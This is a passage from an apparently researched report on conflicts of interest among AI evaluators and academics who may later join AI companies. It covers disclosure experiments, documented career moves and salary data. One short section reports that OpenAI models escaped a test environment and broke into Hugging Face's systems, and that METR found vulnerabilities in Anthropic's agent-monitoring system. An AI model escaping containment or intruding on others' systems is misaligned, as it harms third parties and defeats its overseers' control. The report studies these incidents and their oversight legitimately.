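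The advisers' private estimates differed little between the three groups, unlike those of the agents in the E-Settle experiment, so most of the exaggeration seems to have been deliberate. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure increased it because advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice, and may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

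People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. In a dissertation that shares the 2005 paper's main title, Cain describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the prices of four houses, and each adviser stayed with the same estimator throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

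In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse. They also suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That is less reassuring for AI evaluation, because the developer usually chooses the evaluator but the public relies on the result. Gujarat's auditors also competed for business, partly by offering clients leniency.

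### When disclosure led advisers to avoid the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can get rid of their conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin-jar experiment couldn't do. Each adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and advised someone who could see only a small corner of it. The advisee earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots of the true number.

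In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, and disclosure again made the advice more biased. Advisers overstated the number of dots by 92 on average when they had to disclose this incentive, and by 29 when they didn't.

In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose to earn $5 if the estimate was accurate, or to accept a conflict of interest and earn $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason.

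A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and about 24% when they could choose whether to disclose. All of the benefit of disclosure came from advisers who declined the conflict, since those who accepted it overstated the number by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it.

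*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. This objection seems to apply at least partly to the dot experiments, because the advisers knew the exact answer and could inflate it only by lying. An AI evaluator rarely knows the exact answer, and one who sincerely believes that a possible job won't affect their judgement has less reason to give up the job talks.

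### Disclosing the hope of a job

These experiments suggest that disclosure is most useful when the evaluator can avoid the conflict or the reader can correct for it. Evaluators can avoid part of the conflict from a possible future job by postponing job talks or staying off the project, and having to disclose talks might encourage them to do so. It is much harder for them to stop hoping for a job, or to stop having skills that AI companies want. Cain warns that people may respond to a disclosure rule by avoiding only the technical conditions that trigger it. For example, an evaluator who waited until the report was out before contacting a recruiter would have nothing to disclose, but would have had the same reason to soften it.

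Readers would find it very hard to correct for the conflict, and even a clear warning may not help them. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no significant difference to their answers.

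Those students knew which way someone was trying to push them, but a reader who learns that an evaluator is in job talks doesn't know whether the evaluator is trying to please the company or to impress it with rigour. When METR disclosed such talks in its assessment of Anthropic, the company's redactions also made it hard for readers to check METR's judgements.

If the head of an evaluation team learns before work begins that an evaluator is in job talks with an AI company, they can move the evaluator to another project or ask a colleague to repeat the most important tests. A public notice of the talks might be more useful if a second team without the conflict had evaluated the same model. In experiments by the law professor Robertson, mandatory disclosure improved lay people's decisions when they could also turn to an unbiased adviser.

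## Career moves between AI evaluators, government institutes and AI companies

No known study has counted how many people have left METR, Apollo Research, the UK's AISI or the American CAISI for frontier AI companies. A few cases are on record, mostly because the people who moved, or critics, wrote about them. People have moved in both directions, but the recorded cases are too few to estimate how often.

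### The moves on record

| Direction | Known cases |
|---|---|
| From an evaluator or government institute to a frontier AI company | Elizabeth Kelly, from the US institute to Anthropic; an Apollo Research employee, to Google DeepMind |
| From a frontier AI company to an evaluator or government institute | Beth Barnes and Tom Cunningham, from OpenAI to METR; Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind to AISI; Paul Christiano, from OpenAI to the US institute, with a non-profit in between |
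| From an evaluator or government institute to somewhere else | Irving, from AISI to a new non-profit; two co-founders of Apollo Research, to Goodfire |
| From a funder or policy post to a frontier AI company | Joe Carlsmith and Matt Clifford, both to Anthropic |

More of these people went from companies to evaluators than the other way, but that may only reflect whose moves get noticed. Barnes founded METR and Christiano was the US institute's head of safety, so their earlier jobs are well known. A junior tester's move from AISI to OpenAI would not be reported. Goodfire doesn't build the most capable models, so only two of the moves took someone from testing models, or from running a body that tests them, to a company that does.

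Calculating the yearly rate at which an evaluator's staff leave for AI companies would require the number of people who left for them and the total number of staff. The rate would vary widely from year to year because the numbers are so small. METR had 35 people in August 2026, so one departure to an AI company would be 3% of its staff, and three would be 9%. Leavers could be traced through LinkedIn, as Bien and Prasad did with the FDA's drug reviewers, but this would miss people who applied to a company and were rejected.

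A table of job placements from a training programme would also leave out where people hope to work later. MATS, for example, pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and its alumni go on to both companies and evaluators. The table would not show that someone had joined an evaluator after Anthropic rejected them and planned to apply again. That person has a prospective employment conflict from the first day, but the table would count them as a success for independent evaluation.

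The only large count of moves to AI companies is of policy officials. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, launched a tracker listing 98 former senior Biden administration staff who had joined companies in the AI industry. A week later it put the total at more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, the most at any AI firm. Like the GAO's counts of defence officials, the tracker doesn't show how anyone behaved before leaving government. Many of these people also had to find new jobs when the administration changed. And since the tracker covers the White House and federal agencies generally, it is very weak evidence about people who test models.

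### What evaluators earn

METR pays extremely well for a non-profit. Its job advert for researchers in Berkeley, *Member of Technical Staff*, offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Business Insider reported the same upper figure in August 2026, according to 金融界's Chinese summary, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and wanted to be many times larger, but couldn't find enough people. A few weeks later METR advertised a cyberforensics post at $402,048 to $578,583, a salary noted in Ottenheimer's hostile blog post, *METR DFIR Role* (2026).

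METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs. If so, a METR researcher who moved to Anthropic might gain little in salary. But AI companies also give employees shares, which a non-profit can't do, so most of the pay gap for METR researchers is probably in shares. Outsiders can't easily estimate this gap, because job adverts list salaries but rarely the value of share awards. For a METR researcher, a gap like the $400,000 a year in the earlier worked example would have to come almost entirely from shares.

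High pay at METR should weaken its staff's incentive to soften their findings in the hope of a job at an AI company, so METR's donors are in effect already paying for a safeguard. Government institutes probably can't offer anything close to $500,000, so their staff may have much more to gain from such a move.

The shortage of skilled researchers probably also reduces the conflict of interest. If companies struggle to find them as much as METR does, they are unlikely to reject one over a harsh report. But the shortage also makes companies more likely to try to recruit the evaluators they meet, and evaluators who expect to be approached may be influenced by that prospect when they write their reports.

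### Three people who moved

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in early February 2025, about a year after her appointment and shortly after Donald Trump took office, which left the institute's direction uncertain. According to the Daily Beast, she joined Anthropic in March, which would put the two jobs weeks apart. The biography in her article *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025) confirms both posts and gives her title at Anthropic as Head of Beneficial Deployments.

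Kelly's case is the clearest known example of someone moving from a senior post at a government AI institute to a company the institute tested. It is not evidence that the institute treated Anthropic leniently. The change of president is reason enough for a political appointee to leave, and Kelly writes that she was drawn to Anthropic by the chance to spread AI's benefits beyond the richest organisations. Her article is about helping charities use AI, not about safety testing. To learn whether the prospect of the job had any effect, one would need to know when she first considered it and whether the institute treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI after that.

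In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recounts that he left DeepMind to join the government institute AISI in December 2023, started work there in April 2024 and rose from research director to chief scientist. About two years later he announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a non-profit to do alignment research rather than join an AI company. He planned to continue advising AISI.

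Irving also says that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now considers that a mistake and attributes it partly to "AI lab blinders" and groupthink. His account sounds a lot like cultural capture, though he may simply have learned more about independent research by doing it. His earlier belief would also strengthen the conflict of interest over future jobs, because an evaluator who thinks the important work happens only inside companies will want to join one even if the pay is no better.

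Joe Carlsmith came to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, rather than from an evaluator or a government institute. He led a team there that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that he left at the end of October 2025 and would start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design the character of its model Claude. Anthropic hired him even though he had written reports warning about AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. That is mild evidence that Anthropic doesn't demand reassuring opinions from the people it hires, though a company can tolerate a warning about AI in general much more easily than criticism of its own product.

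Unlike evaluators, funders don't write findings about models, but they can still matter because they help decide which evaluators exist. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave Apollo Research some of its early money. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both employers before he published it, and told readers so. He already had the job, so hope of an offer can't have affected what he wrote.

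### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford's move caused the biggest public row, although he wasn't an evaluator either. He wrote the UK government's AI plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. The news that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, within a policy team of 70, and would remain chair of ARIA.

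The government had known about Clifford's plan for almost five weeks. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote in a letter to Parliament that officials learned of it on 31 July and assessed whether he could do both jobs. In August they agreed on safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there would be protections against the company gaining from information he had obtained at ARIA.

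The arrangement lasted five days after the job became public. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called it a "clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and whether it would consider any conflict too serious to manage through recusal. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

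Accounts differ on why Matt Clifford left ARIA. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford said he had just completed his first term and didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observes that the facts fit both accounts, and finds it more interesting that a government department had reviewed and cleared the arrangement.

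Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked when Clifford had told ministers about the job and what criteria the department had used in a letter of 7 September, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He also asked whether the government would publish its assessment and review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

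McDonald's letter to Onwurah on 18 September disclosed that Clifford would stay on as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. The conditions were stricter for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited the company. He also had to avoid using his position to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but asked his officials to look at strengthening the department's process. He didn't answer Onwurah's question about which conflicts would be too serious to be managed by recusal.

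Nearly all of this argument was about Clifford holding two jobs at once. A prospective employment conflict would have begun earlier, when he first thought seriously about working for Anthropic, but McDonald's letter gives only the date officials found out. Nothing public suggests that Clifford favoured Anthropic at ARIA before or after that date. If he had, most of the MPs' questions would not have revealed it, because they concerned safeguards for the period after he accepted the job. If he had resigned the day he accepted, there would probably have been no row, but the earlier period would have been just as hard to check.

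### Are career links evidence of bias?

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, started an online argument about whether evaluators can be independent of AI companies when their staff have such close ties to them. The adviser pointed out that METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that another METR leader had also come from OpenAI. The adviser also listed the US institute's head of safety, a couple of Apollo employees who used to work at OpenAI, and the people who had left Apollo for Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The adviser accepted that hiring a few senior people from industry can be good, but objected to the overall pattern. The adviser has a stake in the argument, having also recommended ControlAI as a better choice for donors.

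Only one person in these examples, the Apollo employee who went to Google DeepMind, moved from an evaluator to a frontier AI company. Most of the others had already left such a company. The examples are therefore better evidence of shared background, and perhaps cultural capture, than of evaluators softening reports in the hope of a job.

A defender of evaluations replied that the same thing happens in financial regulation, where agencies hire from Wall Street because few other people understand it. AI expertise is scarce too. The defender thought it fairer to criticise particular decisions by evaluators than to infer misconduct from associations between people. The defender thought the adviser made a much better point in reporting that insiders were afraid to criticise companies publicly in case they lost access to the models.

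The adviser, who had made both criticisms, answered that there was no need to choose. More importantly, people can hide what they do, and even honest conduct takes a long time to document. Career histories are less accurate evidence, but there are more of them and they are harder to fake. Another participant took up the cultural side of the complaint, arguing that evaluators and company safety teams belong to one social circle with similar beliefs, and that it would help to have some competent evaluators from outside it.

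An evaluator's career links to AI companies are evidence that they might soften a report, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common such links are among evaluators who wouldn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of evaluators would soften a report and that 60% of those have worked at an AI company. If 50% of the others have also worked at one, learning that an evaluator is a former employee raises the probability of softening from 20% to only 23%. If 10% of the others have worked at one, the probability rises to 60%. Where experts are scarce and most have passed through the same few companies, the first case is likely to be closer to the truth, and a CV is then a poor basis for accusing anyone.

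A 3-point rise in suspicion wouldn't justify rejecting someone's work, but it might still justify a precaution, such as asking a colleague to repeat a test. Precautions can also be justified without catching anybody, which matters if misconduct would be as hard to observe as the adviser says.

### What METR found inside the companies

The best reply to the adviser's charge is that evaluators have published findings unfavorable to the companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

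OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. The incident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls, and the two organisations published a report on it. They acknowledged that they couldn't query the main model involved, and that there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

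Anthropic invited METR back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported in October that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. That is about a sixth of METR's staff as of August. In seven months, METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, disputed the wording of the company's August risk report, and ended up with far more people inside the company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators can't publish anything unwelcome without losing their access.

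### Why a critical report can still be a soft one

Readers of a critical report can't compare the problems it includes with the problems the evaluators knew about. A team that finds ten weaknesses and reports eight may produce the same report as a team that finds eight and reports them all. The OpenAI report is also weak evidence because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident themselves, so METR and Redwood weren't revealing a secret by treating it as serious.

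Companies also welcome some bad news. A security team wants to hear about a hole in its monitoring because it can fix it, and whoever found the hole looks worth hiring. A finding that a model shouldn't have gone on sale, or that the company has crossed one of its own risk thresholds, costs the company more and can't be fixed quickly. An evaluator who wanted a job might therefore be thorough about repairable faults and gentle about everything else, and the report would still contain plenty of criticism. The experiment by Bauer and colleagues on auditors' leniency after a severe finding suggests the same danger exists even when nobody is looking for a job.

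METR's August review does not fit this pattern well, since in it METR challenged Anthropic over such a threshold. But a tough judgement by one METR team on one subject doesn't show that every member of that team, or every other team, would be as tough.

The terms of an assessment can also make a report milder, even if the evaluators don't soften it themselves. Ottenheimer lists the terms of the OpenAI investigation, mostly from METR's own disclosures. By agreement, METR and Redwood did not examine the company's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or OpenAI's own investigation. On the first two visits they worked from 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and they received the full set only on the third. OpenAI donated about $400,000 of credits for the analysis. It could redact the text, and the evaluators incorporated its feedback on "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

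Ottenheimer goes too far in treating these terms as proof that the exercise wasn't independent. Feedback on clarity can improve a report, and METR told readers about the arrangement. But the terms make it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of job prospects. If a passage seems too mild, that might be because of an evaluator's hope of a job at an AI company, OpenAI's comments, or limits on what evidence evaluators were allowed to look for.

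### Why the credit-rating test won't work yet

AI evaluation doesn't yet produce the kind of records that allowed Cornaggia and colleagues to detect inflated credit ratings.

There are too few AI evaluators for researchers to detect a bias in their reports as large as the one among patent examiners. Suppose that four METR employees a year left for AI companies, which would be a lot for an organisation of 35, and that each had worked on three reports about their future employer. Researchers would then get 12 relevant reports a year and need about 40 years to collect the 475 required to detect such a bias. In practice it would take longer, because reports by the same team on successive models aren't independent of each other.

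Most reports are also joint work. Suppose one person in a team of six favoured the company, and this shifted the report by a sixth as much as it would have if they had written it alone. A study would then need 36 times as many reports to detect the bias, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. The effect might be much larger if that person led the team, as lead analysts do at Moody's. Lists of authors don't help much, since they rarely show who ran which test or who decided that a result wasn't worrying.

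Even with enough reports, researchers would have no common scale for comparing them. A credit rating of AA is one notch above AA-minus for any company. Anthropic and METR had an important disagreement over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but nobody can convert it into notches, and comparing it with an AISI score for hacking or an Apollo finding about scheming is even harder. Researchers could ask experts to grade each report's severity without knowing who wrote it, but the experts would be grading how severe the report sounded. To judge whether it was too mild, they would need the underlying evidence, some of which the company may have redacted.

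Comparing an evaluator's reports over time is similarly difficult because AI developers replace their models every few months. A credit analyst rates the same company for years, and its finances usually change gradually. If an evaluator's reports on Anthropic became more favorable over a year, the newer models might really have been safer, and only a second team with similar access could determine whether they were.

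The last obstacle is that outsiders never see the drafts. The first draft would show what the evaluators thought before the company commented, and comparing it with the published version would show who had asked for which changes. For the OpenAI report, researchers have only the version written after OpenAI's feedback. Even the first draft wouldn't show whether the evaluators had stopped trying to elicit the model's capabilities too soon.

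Evaluators could remove some of these obstacles with fairly little effort. Each member of a team could write down a private severity score before the group discussed its findings, and the organisation could keep those scores, its drafts and a record of where people went when they left. Researchers could then compare future leavers with colleagues who had seen the same evidence, without needing a second evaluator or a common scale across reports. The comparison would still need years of departures, and it would miss any bias that the whole team shared.

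## Academics whose likely employers are AI companies

University researchers who hope to work at an AI company can also have a conflict of interest, but they choose what to study. A professor who hopes to work at Anthropic can study something else, while an evaluator who has agreed to test an Anthropic model has to report something about it. The hope of a job could therefore affect which questions academics ask as well as how they answer them. The main studies of academics who left for industry measure how much they published and how often they were cited, not whether they had been lenient toward their future employers.

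### Choosing what to study

Suppose a doctoral student finds that one company's model gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. The student could name the company in the paper's title, present the result as a weakness of language models in general, repeat the test on an older model from a developer that isn't hiring, or drop the project. If the student had tested only that company's model, presenting the flaw as a general one would soften the finding. The public would learn even less if the student dropped the project, though that wouldn't count as softening because there would be no published finding.

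Each of these choices can also have a good reason. Other researchers can repeat a test exactly if anyone can download the model, and many flaws are common to all language models. Students have to earn a living, so it makes sense for them to learn skills that employers want. A list of someone's papers doesn't show why they made these choices.

Recusal and look-back reviews don't help much when academics choose not to study a model's flaws. An academic has no assignment to withdraw from, and nobody can review a paper that was never written. But anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so another research group may study a flaw that one group avoids. Suppose three groups could each study a flaw, and each has a 30% chance of choosing not to. If they decide independently, all three will skip it only about 3% of the time. If they all skip it for the same reason, such as wanting jobs at the same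 company, the figure could be as high as 30%.

### How many leave for industry

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin made an early count of AI professors leaving North American universities. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives their preliminary figure of 221 who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* gives their published count of 211 departures, of which 149 were to industry jobs (about ten a year) and 62 were to found startups.

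*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured moves between universities and industry more broadly. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and others, 2025), found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. The follow-up covers 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to the literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026).

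Researchers who join companies often stop publishing, so they disappear from publication records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks them by linking the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. Over the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. These figures count moves to any employer that isn't a university or college, including hospitals, so they overstate moves to AI companies. They also stop before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they may understate the current rate.

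Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these more recent figures for people who have just finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada.

| Year | To industry | To academia | To government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The table leaves out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to 63%. The figure of about 70% that people still cite also includes them, but it is for 2022.

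Stanford HAI argues that this trend challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities. Even if it does, it doesn't show that fewer academics have a conflict of interest, because industry also hired slightly more new PhD graduates in 2024 than in 2022. Universities hired 66 more, but some of those people will hope to join a company later.

The 2026 evidence on professors is mostly names and rough counts. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites The Atlantic's estimate that four leading AI companies employ at least 80 current or former professors, and reports that "I'm joining Anthropic" has become a running joke among academics. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises The Information's reporting on four recent moves. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month, and Rahul Jain of the University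 of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply this year and that he expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

### Who has most to gain from pleasing a company

An academic's incentive to soften a paper depends on how much a job at an AI company is worth and how much a milder paper would improve the chance of getting it, both of which change over a career.

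A doctoral student looking for an internship has a short publication record, so one paper can be much of what a company knows about them. But the company is probably looking for technical skill. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to academic jobs. A student who wants to work at one of those firms may therefore gain more from a paper that criticizes the firm harshly but gets into a good conference than from a milder paper that is rejected. This fits the theory that people try to get hired by doing rigorous work, though the papers that helped researchers in the study get hired may not have been about any company.

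Postdocs are probably under the most pressure. Their contracts run out after a few years and their publication records are still short. If no permanent university job opens up, a company may be the best way to stay in research. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, a difference that matters more to someone on a postdoc's salary than on a professor's.

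The most successful professors have far more money to gain. By 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year, while the top 1% in universities earned $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. The industry figure counts shares only once people have received them and options only once they have used them, so the real difference was probably larger. But one paper criticising a company will hardly change a famous professor's long record, and tenure protects them if the company takes offence.

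Industry's research resources also attract these professors, so a university pay rise wouldn't remove their incentive to work there. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up industry's computing resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, also from Berkeley, joined DeepMind because she needed more data, computing power and money for her safety research than a university could provide.

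Even a tenured professor who doesn't want to leave has something to lose by offending Google or OpenAI if their laboratory attracts good students partly because its graduates get jobs there. Japanese ministries that find jobs for their retiring officials have a similar reason not to offend employers. None of the studies of academic careers described here measured this, and doing so would be difficult because the professor never changes jobs.

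Professors who work for both a university and a company have a current conflict of interest as well as a prospective one. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies used to let established academics keep part-time university posts. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. A New York University professor told Fortune that it had, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The true figures are probably higher, since the records miss most consulting work.

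An academic's field matters as much as their career stage. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the highest award in mathematics. It is hard to see how he could have slanted a theorem in OpenAI's favor. But an economist's findings on whether AI destroys jobs affect how the public and politicians treat AI companies. Tiku reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists of AI and work, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, between May and July 2026. In September, the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing staff to AI companies, and *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) names two of the school's professors who will be away this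 year. None of these moves is evidence that anyone had softened their earlier work. But economists still at universities can now see that AI companies pay for expertise in the questions on which the public most needs independent answers.

### Funding, affiliation and later jobs

Most research on industry's influence over academics concerns money they have already received or companies they already work for, so it can't show how the hope of a future job affects their research.

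*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's. It argues that both industries have used grants to look responsible, influence universities and the questions scientists ask, and find receptive academics. The comparison shows how influence could work, but similar methods don't prove similar effects. Tobacco companies were also defending a product whose main danger was already clear, whereas AI companies fund a lot of research into dangers that nobody understands well yet.

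*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) also measures funding. It finds that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers 2% more often than papers with other funding do, and tend to cite newer work. The 2% difference is small, and papers that cite the same work can still reach different conclusions.

Studies comparing researchers by current affiliation have found differences in what they study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews work by Klinger and others showing that AI research concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when company researchers take part. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies' own safety research focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear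 in use, such as bias. Students who want a company job can see this pattern, and if they choose their topics to match, universities could come to neglect the same problems, even if every published finding were accurate.

Affiliation is also a poor measure of job prospects. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language-processing research, counts a paper as an industry paper if at least one author works in industry. Under that rule, a paper by a student who will start at Google next month counts as independent.

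The most detailed recent study of industry ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), covers social media rather than AI. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had funded or employed, or who had written papers with those companies' staff. Such ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern could reflect bias, since a company would presumably prefer researchers to study its users' mistakes rather than its product's design. A simpler explanation is that researchers who already study individual users may find more reasons to work with the companies. The study covers only past ties, and employment was the rarest kind.

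Studies of academics who later took industry jobs cover the relevant people, but they haven't compared those people's research conclusions with other academics'. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with those who moved to another university. After three years, those who joined industry published about 64% fewer papers than their earlier output and the comparison group would predict, while their patents rose more than sixfold. The drop in papers is a measurable loss of public knowledge, whether or not the prospect of an industry job biased what the researchers wrote before they left.

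The same comparison could test for softening. Researchers could compare what academics wrote about an AI company in the two years before joining it with what other academics wrote about that company in the two years before moving to another university. Academic papers suit this better than evaluators' reports because many of them report results from the same test for models from several companies. If Anthropic's models did better in papers by people who then joined Anthropic than the same models did in other people's papers, that would resemble the inflated credit ratings that Cornaggia and colleagues found. An author could still have joined Anthropic because its models did well, so the timing would matter. The comparison would also miss papers that people decided not to write.

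### Do academics hold back criticism?

Akash writes in a forum post, *Akash's Shortform*, that many people entering AI safety hope to work for an AI company one day because of the impact they could have there, the pay and the prestige. According to Akash, they believe that AI companies would not hire them if they had a reputation for criticising the companies or their leaders, and Akash thinks they are right. The post gives an insider's impression and presents no data.

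People could hold back criticism even if Akash is wrong about the companies. A student who believes that OpenAI won't hire its critics won't publish criticism of it, and so will never learn whether the belief is true. If mistaken beliefs like this are the main problem, companies could easily reduce it by hiring some of their critics and saying so publicly. Anthropic hired Carlsmith, but this is only a partial example because his warnings were about AI in general.

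Public criticism from academics is weaker evidence against Akash's claim than it looks. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) warn that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in a "Silicon Tower" as colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas leave for companies. But they have already decided against joining one, so they have less to lose by speaking out. Refuting the claim would require examples of academics who criticised a company while they still wanted to work there, and a reasonable estimate of how many others kept quiet.

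An anonymous survey could help, but people may still not admit to holding back. A list experiment could reduce this problem by hiding individual answers. Half of a random sample of AI academics would read four harmless statements and say only how many were true of them. The other half would read the same four and a fifth: "I have dropped or toned down a criticism of an AI company because I might want to work there." If the average answer was 1.9 in the first half and 2.1 in the second, the fifth statement would be true of about 20% of academics, but nobody could tell which ones. The method needs a large sample because even with 400 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

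### What authors have to declare

Journals ask authors to declare competing interests. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, *Nature* covers the past three years, *PNAS* the past four and *Science* the past five. An author who interned at Google two years ago would have to declare it at all three if they treat internships as employment. But an author who has applied to start at Google next summer may have no past tie to declare, and extending the period further back would not cover the application. Journals would have to ask separately about applications, offers and planned jobs.

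Authors often fail to declare even the ties that journals ask about. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a tie within the journal's disclosure period in 49% of the articles, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie. Some of these authors may have made an honest mistake, since the study counted funding from any of the four companies, even if the article was about another company's platform. An undeclared job application would be much harder to detect.

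An accepted job offer is the easiest prospective employment conflict to declare, because it is dated and in writing. Applications are more sensitive, because few people want their head of department to read in a journal that they are trying to leave. Authors could tell the editor about applications in confidence, and the editor could consider them when choosing reviewers. This would work only if the editors were themselves independent of the companies. In the social media study, 34% of the academic editors had ties to at least one of the four companies. Editors with a tie recent enough to declare had handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned the editor's tie.

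## Measured effects of cooling-off periods and employment restrictions

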